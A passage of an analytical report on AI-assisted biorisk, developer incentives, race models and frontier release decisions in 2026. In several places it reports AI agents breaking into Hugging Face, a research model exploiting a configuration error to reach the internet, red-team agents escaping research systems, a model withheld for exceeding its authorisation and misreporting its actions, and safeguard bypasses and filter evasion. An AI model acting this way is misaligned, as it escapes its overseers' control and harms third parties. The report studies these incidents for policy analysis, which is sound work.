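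SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models made frequent errors, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). Hong and colleagues had also found that the AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right materials no more often.

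The novices were held back by bad advice as well as a lack of manual skill, so more accurate models could remove part of the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the models in the trial, which shows that one cause of failure has weakened. They did not test novices in the laboratory with the newer models, so their analysis does not show how many more people would succeed.

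A trial with 2026 models would answer that question better. Active Site scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026, but Hindustan Times points out that models will probably have improved again by the time the results come out. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four frontier models while it ran, according to Righetti's account for METR. He proposes running trials about every six months to check the results of quicker tests. He notes that this works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after its release, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

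### Five cases from Anthropic's records

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it was the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform. The scientists all worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and reached it through resellers or by disguising their location.

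| Subject of the research | Institutional link | What Claude did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing a mosquito-borne virus | State grant, with work planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible research institution | Older, weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and editing |
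| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | State-associated laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | State-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones |
| Redesigned toxins | National research programme | Helped with computer design and progress reports |

All five projects could have had legitimate purposes. The venom researcher was looking for painkillers and other medicines. The work on viruses related to smallpox focused on weakening them, which can help in making vaccines. The bird flu research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, though it could also help someone create a dangerous one. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm, and it chose not to name their countries or institutions.

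Some of the behaviour looks more suspicious than the science. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain agents vague in official reports. The people behind the mosquito-borne virus case ran a service for dozens of researchers, and they changed it so that questions Claude would refuse went to models with weaker safeguards. But evasion alone does not establish an intention to build weapons, because scientists in countries without access to Claude have an ordinary reason to hide their location, and researchers anywhere may find safety filters a nuisance.

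The amount of help varied. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged the benefit to be mainly clerical because its filters had kept the work on its weakest models. Opus 5, a much stronger model, supplied the central hypothesis and experimental design for the grant application drafted in an hour. That could save an expert a great deal of time, but an application is far from a completed experiment.

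These cases are weak evidence about terrorists or other non-state actors. The researchers already had training, and at least some had laboratories and state funding. A small clandestine group would find these three things the hardest to get. The cases are more relevant to whether AI could speed up a government programme. They also show that people can keep using a commercial model after a ban. The operator of the service for virologists regained access within days, and a terrorist might try the same resellers.

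The absence of a terrorist case is also not strong evidence that no terrorist has tried. Anthropic warns that only unsophisticated users are likely to state a violent purpose, while others can disguise their questions as normal science. The company sees only activity on its own platform. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says its five cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

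Anthropic uses the cases to argue that it should give its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. It chose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot check its judgements without the names or conversations. But the argument doesn't depend on every detail, because a filter that checks one request at a time will often fail to distinguish work on a medicine from work on a weapon when the early research is the same.

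### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Since no test covers a whole attack, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies prediction, surveyed people to estimate the overall risk. Its July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in a given year. The table gives the specialists' median answers. The last column assumes that the risk stays the same for ten years.

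| Situation | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI advance | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same advance, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

On these figures, AI would multiply the risk by five, and safeguards would remove most of the increase. Both estimates are opinions, since no one has observed enough such epidemics to calculate a rate. The final row also assumes controls that do not fully exist. The US screening policy of November 2026 covers only buyers with federal life sciences funding, and people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

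Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but SecureBio's tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the participants' estimate would then imply a current annual risk of about 1.5 per cent, unless safeguards have reduced it. But they made that estimate before the Active Site trial showed that the models of 2025 gave novices little help in a laboratory.

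The trial also tested forecasters' judgement. Hong and colleagues report that, in an accompanying survey, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were about half the prediction for the internet group and a fifth for the AI group. METR says that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests and overestimated what novices could do with it. The first error would make a risk forecast too low and the second would make it too high, so neither shows how to correct the 1.5 per cent figure.

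### Gradual or sudden change

Joe Torres, who led the trial with Righetti, thinks its results should reduce fears about people with no scientific background. He told Hindustan Times that the models quickly produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by Transformer, argues instead that few people want to cause this kind of harm. Her argument, unlike his, would still hold if AI advice improved.

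Zhang and colleagues are more worried. They think AI may already be making a lack of expertise less of an obstacle. Before a model becomes widely available, they want governments and developers either to show that it does not make dangerous biology much easier or to strengthen its safeguards. Their evidence comes from computer tasks, and they acknowledge that the effect in a physical laboratory is an open question.

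The two positions may be compatible if a model has to be highly reliable before it makes much difference. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions and a novice cannot recognise a mistake in any of them. If a model gives the right advice 90 per cent of the time, the novice has about a 12 per cent chance of getting all 20 right. If the model improves to 99 per cent, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. In a trial, most novices would fail with the first model and most might succeed with the second, although its accuracy is only nine percentage points higher.

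These figures are invented, and real laboratory work differs from the example in two ways. People can often see that a step has failed and try it again, so even a less reliable model could be useful to someone patient, and improvement would be more gradual. Novices may also be unable to carry out correct advice. In the Active Site trial, most participants did not finish, even with unlimited attempts within the eight weeks.

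## Why private firms build the technology and how their incentives work

The forecasters who thought an AI-enabled epidemic could be kept unlikely assumed strong safeguards on AI models. Because companies own the models, they decide how strong those safeguards are and when a model is ready for release. Companies own the models largely because few other organisations can pay for them.

### The cost of a frontier model

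Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. The company raised more than $107 billion in November, a record for a stock market debut, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Frontier developers spend much of their money on computing, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing costs at nearly $9 billion for the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion for the third quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company has contracted to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and SpaceXAI, which sells the competing model Grok, up to $120.5 billion by 2029. The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all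 the capacity is running.

Public research budgets are much smaller. For the 2025 fiscal year, the US government requested about $3.3 billion for AI research at civilian agencies, roughly what Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI each month. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres in 2025. Military spending is additional, but much of it buys or adapts systems that companies have already built.

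Companies can spend this much because customers pay for the results. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. A Reuters source said OpenAI had told investors its sales were running at $50 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Governments would also struggle to hire the staff. Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees. Its Nasdaq listing was expected to make thousands of people millionaires on paper, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

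Private firms are leading the development of AGI, whereas the US government funded and controlled the development of its nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project cost the government about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Private companies did much of the work, but they did not own the product. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and a 1946 law gave the government ownership of nearly all the country's fissile material. Companies therefore could not earn more by finishing a bomb sooner or selling it more widely.

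AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A government that took over frontier development would also take over software that banks, hospitals and programmers use every day.

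### When a harmful release is profitable

A company gets the profit from a release but may not pay for all the harm. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company that owes more than it is worth goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss.

In an invented example, a release would bring a firm $2 billion in profit and carry a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the firm is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most its full value. Its own expected loss is therefore only $1 billion, which is less than the profit, so it goes ahead with the release. The other rows of the table change the firm's value and its chance of having to pay.

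| Invented case | Profit | Firm's expected loss | Firm's expected gain | Expected gain for firm and victims together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $100 billion, liable for everything | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | −$8 billion |
| Worth $1.3 trillion, liable for everything | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | −$8 billion |
| Worth $1.3 trillion, one chance in ten of having to pay | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | −$8 billion |

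The $100 billion firm gains from the release as long as the chance of disaster is below 2 per cent. If victims' losses are also counted, the release is worthwhile only if that chance is below 0.2 per cent. The example leaves out benefits to users, who may value a model at much more than they pay for it. If those benefits exceeded $8 billion, the release would be worth the risk by this calculation.

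The table uses $1.3 trillion because that was roughly Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading. A company this valuable has much more to lose than the one in the original example, but its share price depends mostly on expected future profits, and a catastrophe could wipe out that value before any victim was compensated. Victims would also have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the company's model, which could be very hard if a terrorist had used several AI systems, a textbook and a hired laboratory.

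In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company says little about the risks to people other than investors. Anthropic does name cyberattacks and biological weapons as possible misuses, but a prospectus is meant to inform investors about what they might lose.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The liability example has only one firm, but *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a transformative AI first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends the model.

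Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance of avoiding disaster. A disaster would leave every team with nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 minus *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so if *e* is 1, a team gains nothing from a rival's safe victory.

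Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken. If it chooses safety *s* and its lead is *d*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as staying behind is worth at least as much, which sets a limit on the leader's safety:

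*leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

Additional competitors reduce safety because they tend to shrink the lead. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formula gives these results:

| Number of teams | Average lead | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
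| 5 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not estimates of any real risk, but they show how a race can hurt everyone in it. With two teams, each team's expected payoff is one-sixth, compared with one-half if both were completely safe.

The cost of computing may therefore offer some protection by keeping the number of leading developers small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few such programmes could afford computing contracts like Anthropic's.

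Later models differ on whether the danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because they would suffer it whoever caused it and only the prize depends on coming first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing when the risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to pace themselves. Armstrong and his co-authors had earlier found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Both findings could be right, because a firm that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry, but it can also trust an agreement to slow down more easily if it can observe that rival.

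Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that racing is in a racer's interest. They write mainly about countries, and argue that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the second point. Its participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. However, the experiment was a game whose players had no customers, regulators or colleagues.

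The 2016 model has a single finish line and one winner, but AI companies release new models every few months, and a company that falls behind can catch up. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, yet its revenue rose by almost half. If falling behind does so little harm to revenue, firms have less reason to cut safety than the 2016 model implies. They may still fear coming second if they believe that AI will soon speed up its own development and put the leader out of reach. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this acceleration.

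### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company dropped that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This closely matches the formula in the race model, in which a developer can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. It also means the company is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when, according to the model, the danger is greatest.

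The model can also be used to defend the change. If a leader slows down by more than its lead, it loses to a team with lower safety, so pausing alone could make the outcome worse. Anthropic makes a related argument in its share filing, which The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* summarises as the claim that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. That may be true, but it is also what we would expect a company with these commercial interests to say. The argument for continuing also depends on rivals being less careful, and each rival can make the same claim about Anthropic.

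In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if others do.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. It announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Where OpenAI monitored its models, the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run them.

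Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. At the briefing on the pause, chief scientist Jakob Pachocki spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

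OpenAI began a second pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before resuming training.

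OpenAI's account is hard to check from outside. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow down. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils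 New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at the time at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The shelved release is the hardest of these decisions to explain with the race model. OpenAI shelved it only days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available, so OpenAI was giving up a chance to respond. The pauses are weaker evidence of restraint because they were short, followed incidents that had embarrassed the company, and ended once OpenAI judged its own repairs sufficient.

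### Who makes caution pay

OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to do only what it is permitted to do, so a model that oversteps is both dangerous and a bad product.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with this kind of penalty. In each round, two developers choose whether to take precautions, and they divide the market in proportion to their speed. A developer that skips precautions moves faster but earns nothing that round if customers find out. If skipping precautions doubles its speed, it would take two-thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. Assuming precautions cost nothing and there is no extra prize for finishing first, skipping them becomes less profitable than taking them once the chance of exposure rises above one in four.

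People are likely to find out when an agent breaks into another company, because the victim can investigate and complain. They are much less likely to find out when a model gives a little help to someone planning a biological attack, because that customer wants the help and the victims may never learn which model gave it.

Insurers could make a company pay for risk before any harm occurs, by charging more to cover a dangerous release. But a policy covers losses only up to a limit, far below $1 trillion, and insurers can refuse to cover AI at all. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

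Investors have shown little sign of demanding caution. Nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus is about risks, including human extinction, yet the shares sold above the planned price range and rose 17 per cent on the first day. Prospective buyers had lowered their valuations in the preceding weeks, but The Paypers links this to the company's finances and a fall in the stock market. Several companies that bought shares privately, including Nvidia and Google, also sell chips or computing to AI developers and would lose business if development slowed.

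Public shareholders could do little to make Anthropic more cautious. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that they will have no voice in how the company is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, and the law requires Anthropic to balance profit against the public benefit. These arrangements also protect the founders from shareholders who want faster releases. By thezvi's reading, though, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

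Employees have more leverage, since a small workforce brings in so much revenue and skilled researchers can easily find work at a rival. They have sometimes used it, as when several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. But when such people leave, the company loses those most likely to object, and the employees who stay often own shares whose value depends on growth.

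A company can also dismiss its critics. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three say the company never explained in writing what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand. Whichever account is right, other employees may be more reluctant to discuss such concerns with outsiders.

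Commercial pressure therefore explains caution about unreliable agents and security breaches better than caution about biological misuse. Yet companies do restrict biological requests, and Anthropic's filters kept one bird flu researcher, a willing user, on its weakest models. Companies may do this partly because they fear a scandal or future regulation. Their founders may also believe their own warnings, a motive that both the liability example and the race model leave out. Anthropic's founders control the company, but their February policy still makes a pause depend on its lead over competitors.

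## How a firm decides who may use a dangerous capability

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model can shelve the model, release it, or release it with restrictions. To restrict it, the developer can add filters, reserve some functions for vetted customers, or give selected users a less restricted version than the public gets. The leading companies follow the same steps in roughly the same order. They test the model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. They then choose the safeguards and decide who gets access. After the release, they monitor use and ban accounts that break the rules.

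### Tests and thresholds

Testers want to know the most an attacker could get out of a model, so the model's refusals must not limit the test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available tools. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more from the same model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds, which should warn the company before a later version reaches a dangerous level of capability.

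The table paraphrases the main thresholds. The biology column also covers chemical weapons, and in Google's case radiological and nuclear ones.

| Company and level | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons | Separate framework |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significant help in making novel weapons that could do far more damage | Separate framework |
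| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for people with a basic technical background in creating known threats | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
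| Google DeepMind, Tracked | Enough uplift to create a material risk of significant harm | None |
| Google DeepMind, Critical | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic uses the Frontier Compliance Framework for cyber risk. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September 2026 model Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released, but fell into the lower risk category. The company also judged that the model did not reach CB-2.

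These thresholds leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but no test score shows when help to a novice becomes "meaningful". Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

OpenAI measures how much help a model gives compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Neither company can therefore treat a model as harmless merely because rival models are just as dangerous. But rivals count when the companies decide how strong the safeguards must be. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may lower its requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and still protects more than the rival does. Google may likewise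 conclude that its release adds little risk. Each company could be right about its own release, but if all of them reason this way, the least careful developer lowers the standard for everyone, much as in the race models.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the decision to the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or committee.

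Each of the three companies profits from its own releases and also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders take part when the company invites them or, as happened with Fable 5, when a government intervenes.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Classifiers are among the most important safeguards because they can stop a request before the model answers it. Their main difficulty is that malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and a filter catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will almost certainly catch the malicious one, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. In general:

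*false alarms per real hit = (harmless requests × share wrongly flagged) ÷ (malicious requests × share caught)*

| Invented case | Malicious requests | Share caught | Share wrongly flagged | False alarms per real hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in a million | 99% | 0.1% | 1,010 |
| Filter misses less | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| Filter makes fewer wrong flags | 1 in a million | 99% | 0.01% | 101 |
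| Filter covers only higher-risk accounts | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 10 |

Catching more of the malicious requests barely changes the ratio, but concentrating on suspicious accounts changes it a hundredfold. This is one reason for OpenAI to apply stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. Fable 5 is the version of Anthropic's strongest model that the company released to the public in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker Claude model answers instead, so the user still gets help, though of somewhat lower quality. A ban is much worse for the user. At a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag. A company that banned people after a single flag would lose many of its most active customers,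 so it needs to look for patterns over many conversations before banning anyone.

A company has to keep conversations to find patterns of misuse in them. Anthropic required customers to let it store their Fable 5 data for 30 days, and admitted that this harmed its relations with them. It has since developed a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Anthropic says it can still detect misuse this way. Customer review should work well against a rogue employee, but poorly if the customer is the attacker.

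Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign but close to dangerous ones. It calls this band a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the filter should then reach only harmless material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the margin was so wide at launch that the filter blocked almost all biology questions. An update in August reduced blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent. In the starting case above, the same percentage reduction in false alarms would still leave about 150 for each real hit.

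### Dual-use research and trusted access

Even a filter that perfectly identified what help each user wanted would fail when harmless and harmful work require the same help. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic gives both examples, and the projects in its five biology cases also had possible civilian uses.

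Suppose 1,000 virologists ask an identical question and one of them wants to build a weapon. A filter can either block every request, which stops 999 legitimate projects, or allow every request, including the attacker's. Because the questions are identical, interpreting them better doesn't help identify the attacker.

Companies therefore turn to trusted access, giving vetted users capabilities that they withhold from the public. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but it passes professional biology questions to weaker models. Mythos 5.1 is reserved for vetted people and organisations. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government's involvement. Its Cyber Verification Program still offered only certain weaker Claude models with looser cyber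 safeguards, though Anthropic planned to add Mythos models soon. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations.

Vetting can help stop untrained people, who are unlikely to have a laboratory or an employer to vouch for them. It would do much less to stop an insider. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed any vetting. Trusted access also excludes legitimate researchers whose country or institution doesn't qualify, and some may turn to resellers or less restricted models.

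### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access.

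The US government had some influence on who got the model. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations. Anthropic said it had worked for several weeks with partners, including the US government, before the June expansion.

When Anthropic announced the expansion, it said that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it now described as "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic had made the safeguards stronger by making them less precise, knowing that they would block many harmless requests. Its published policies did not require an outsider to confirm that the safeguards were sufficient.

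Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Amodei that the initial selection excluded many vulnerable organisations of all sizes (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic defends its choice by saying that many of its partners maintain software that other organisations rely on, and that it plans to give more organisations access. This is a reasonable way to choose, because a fix to shared software protects everyone who installs it. But such a fix does little for a small hospital whose main weakness is an old machine or a badly configured network. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

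OpenAI took a more open approach in May with its security programme, Daybreak. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, anyone could fill in a short form and ask OpenAI to scan their code. A company can protect more people this way, because it can share what the model finds without giving out the model itself. But OpenAI still decides which requests to accept, and it would have to make sure that whoever requests a scan is entitled to the results.

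Gottheimer also objected to the confidentiality agreements that Glasswing partners had signed. He argued that a large utility or hospital should be able to warn smaller ones that use similar software. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had relaxed the terms. According to Gizmodo, a spokesperson told the newspaper that partners had originally asked for confidentiality and that the programme had since "matured". Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that partners could now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public.

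Keeping details of a flaw from the public was justified, because attackers can exploit it until people install the fix. The same risk did not justify stopping one hospital from privately warning another. Anthropic changed the agreements about a month after the programme began, so this broader restriction was probably unnecessary from the start.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic or lived in the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it complied by shutting off both models for everyone,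 including Americans.

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere.

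Officials may have had a broader reason. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had long doubted whether Anthropic could manage the model's security risks. A call with Amodei on the day of the order reinforced those doubts. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem.

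Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models, because no one can yet make a model that resists every bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

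The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flagged harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why weaknesses in the original safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown. The department may have had other concerns that it didn't publish.

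The dispute arose partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much human effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily others can find or obtain the method

According to Anthropic, the Amazon method would score low on the first two criteria. Anthropic drafted the criteria during a dispute over its own product, but it is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. If the criteria were used, both sides would at least have to say which part of the danger they disagree about.

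In September, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. The public could then do much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to do in June. This supports Anthropic's view that the original finding was minor. It also shows that Anthropic can change what it permits within three months, largely by its own choice.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

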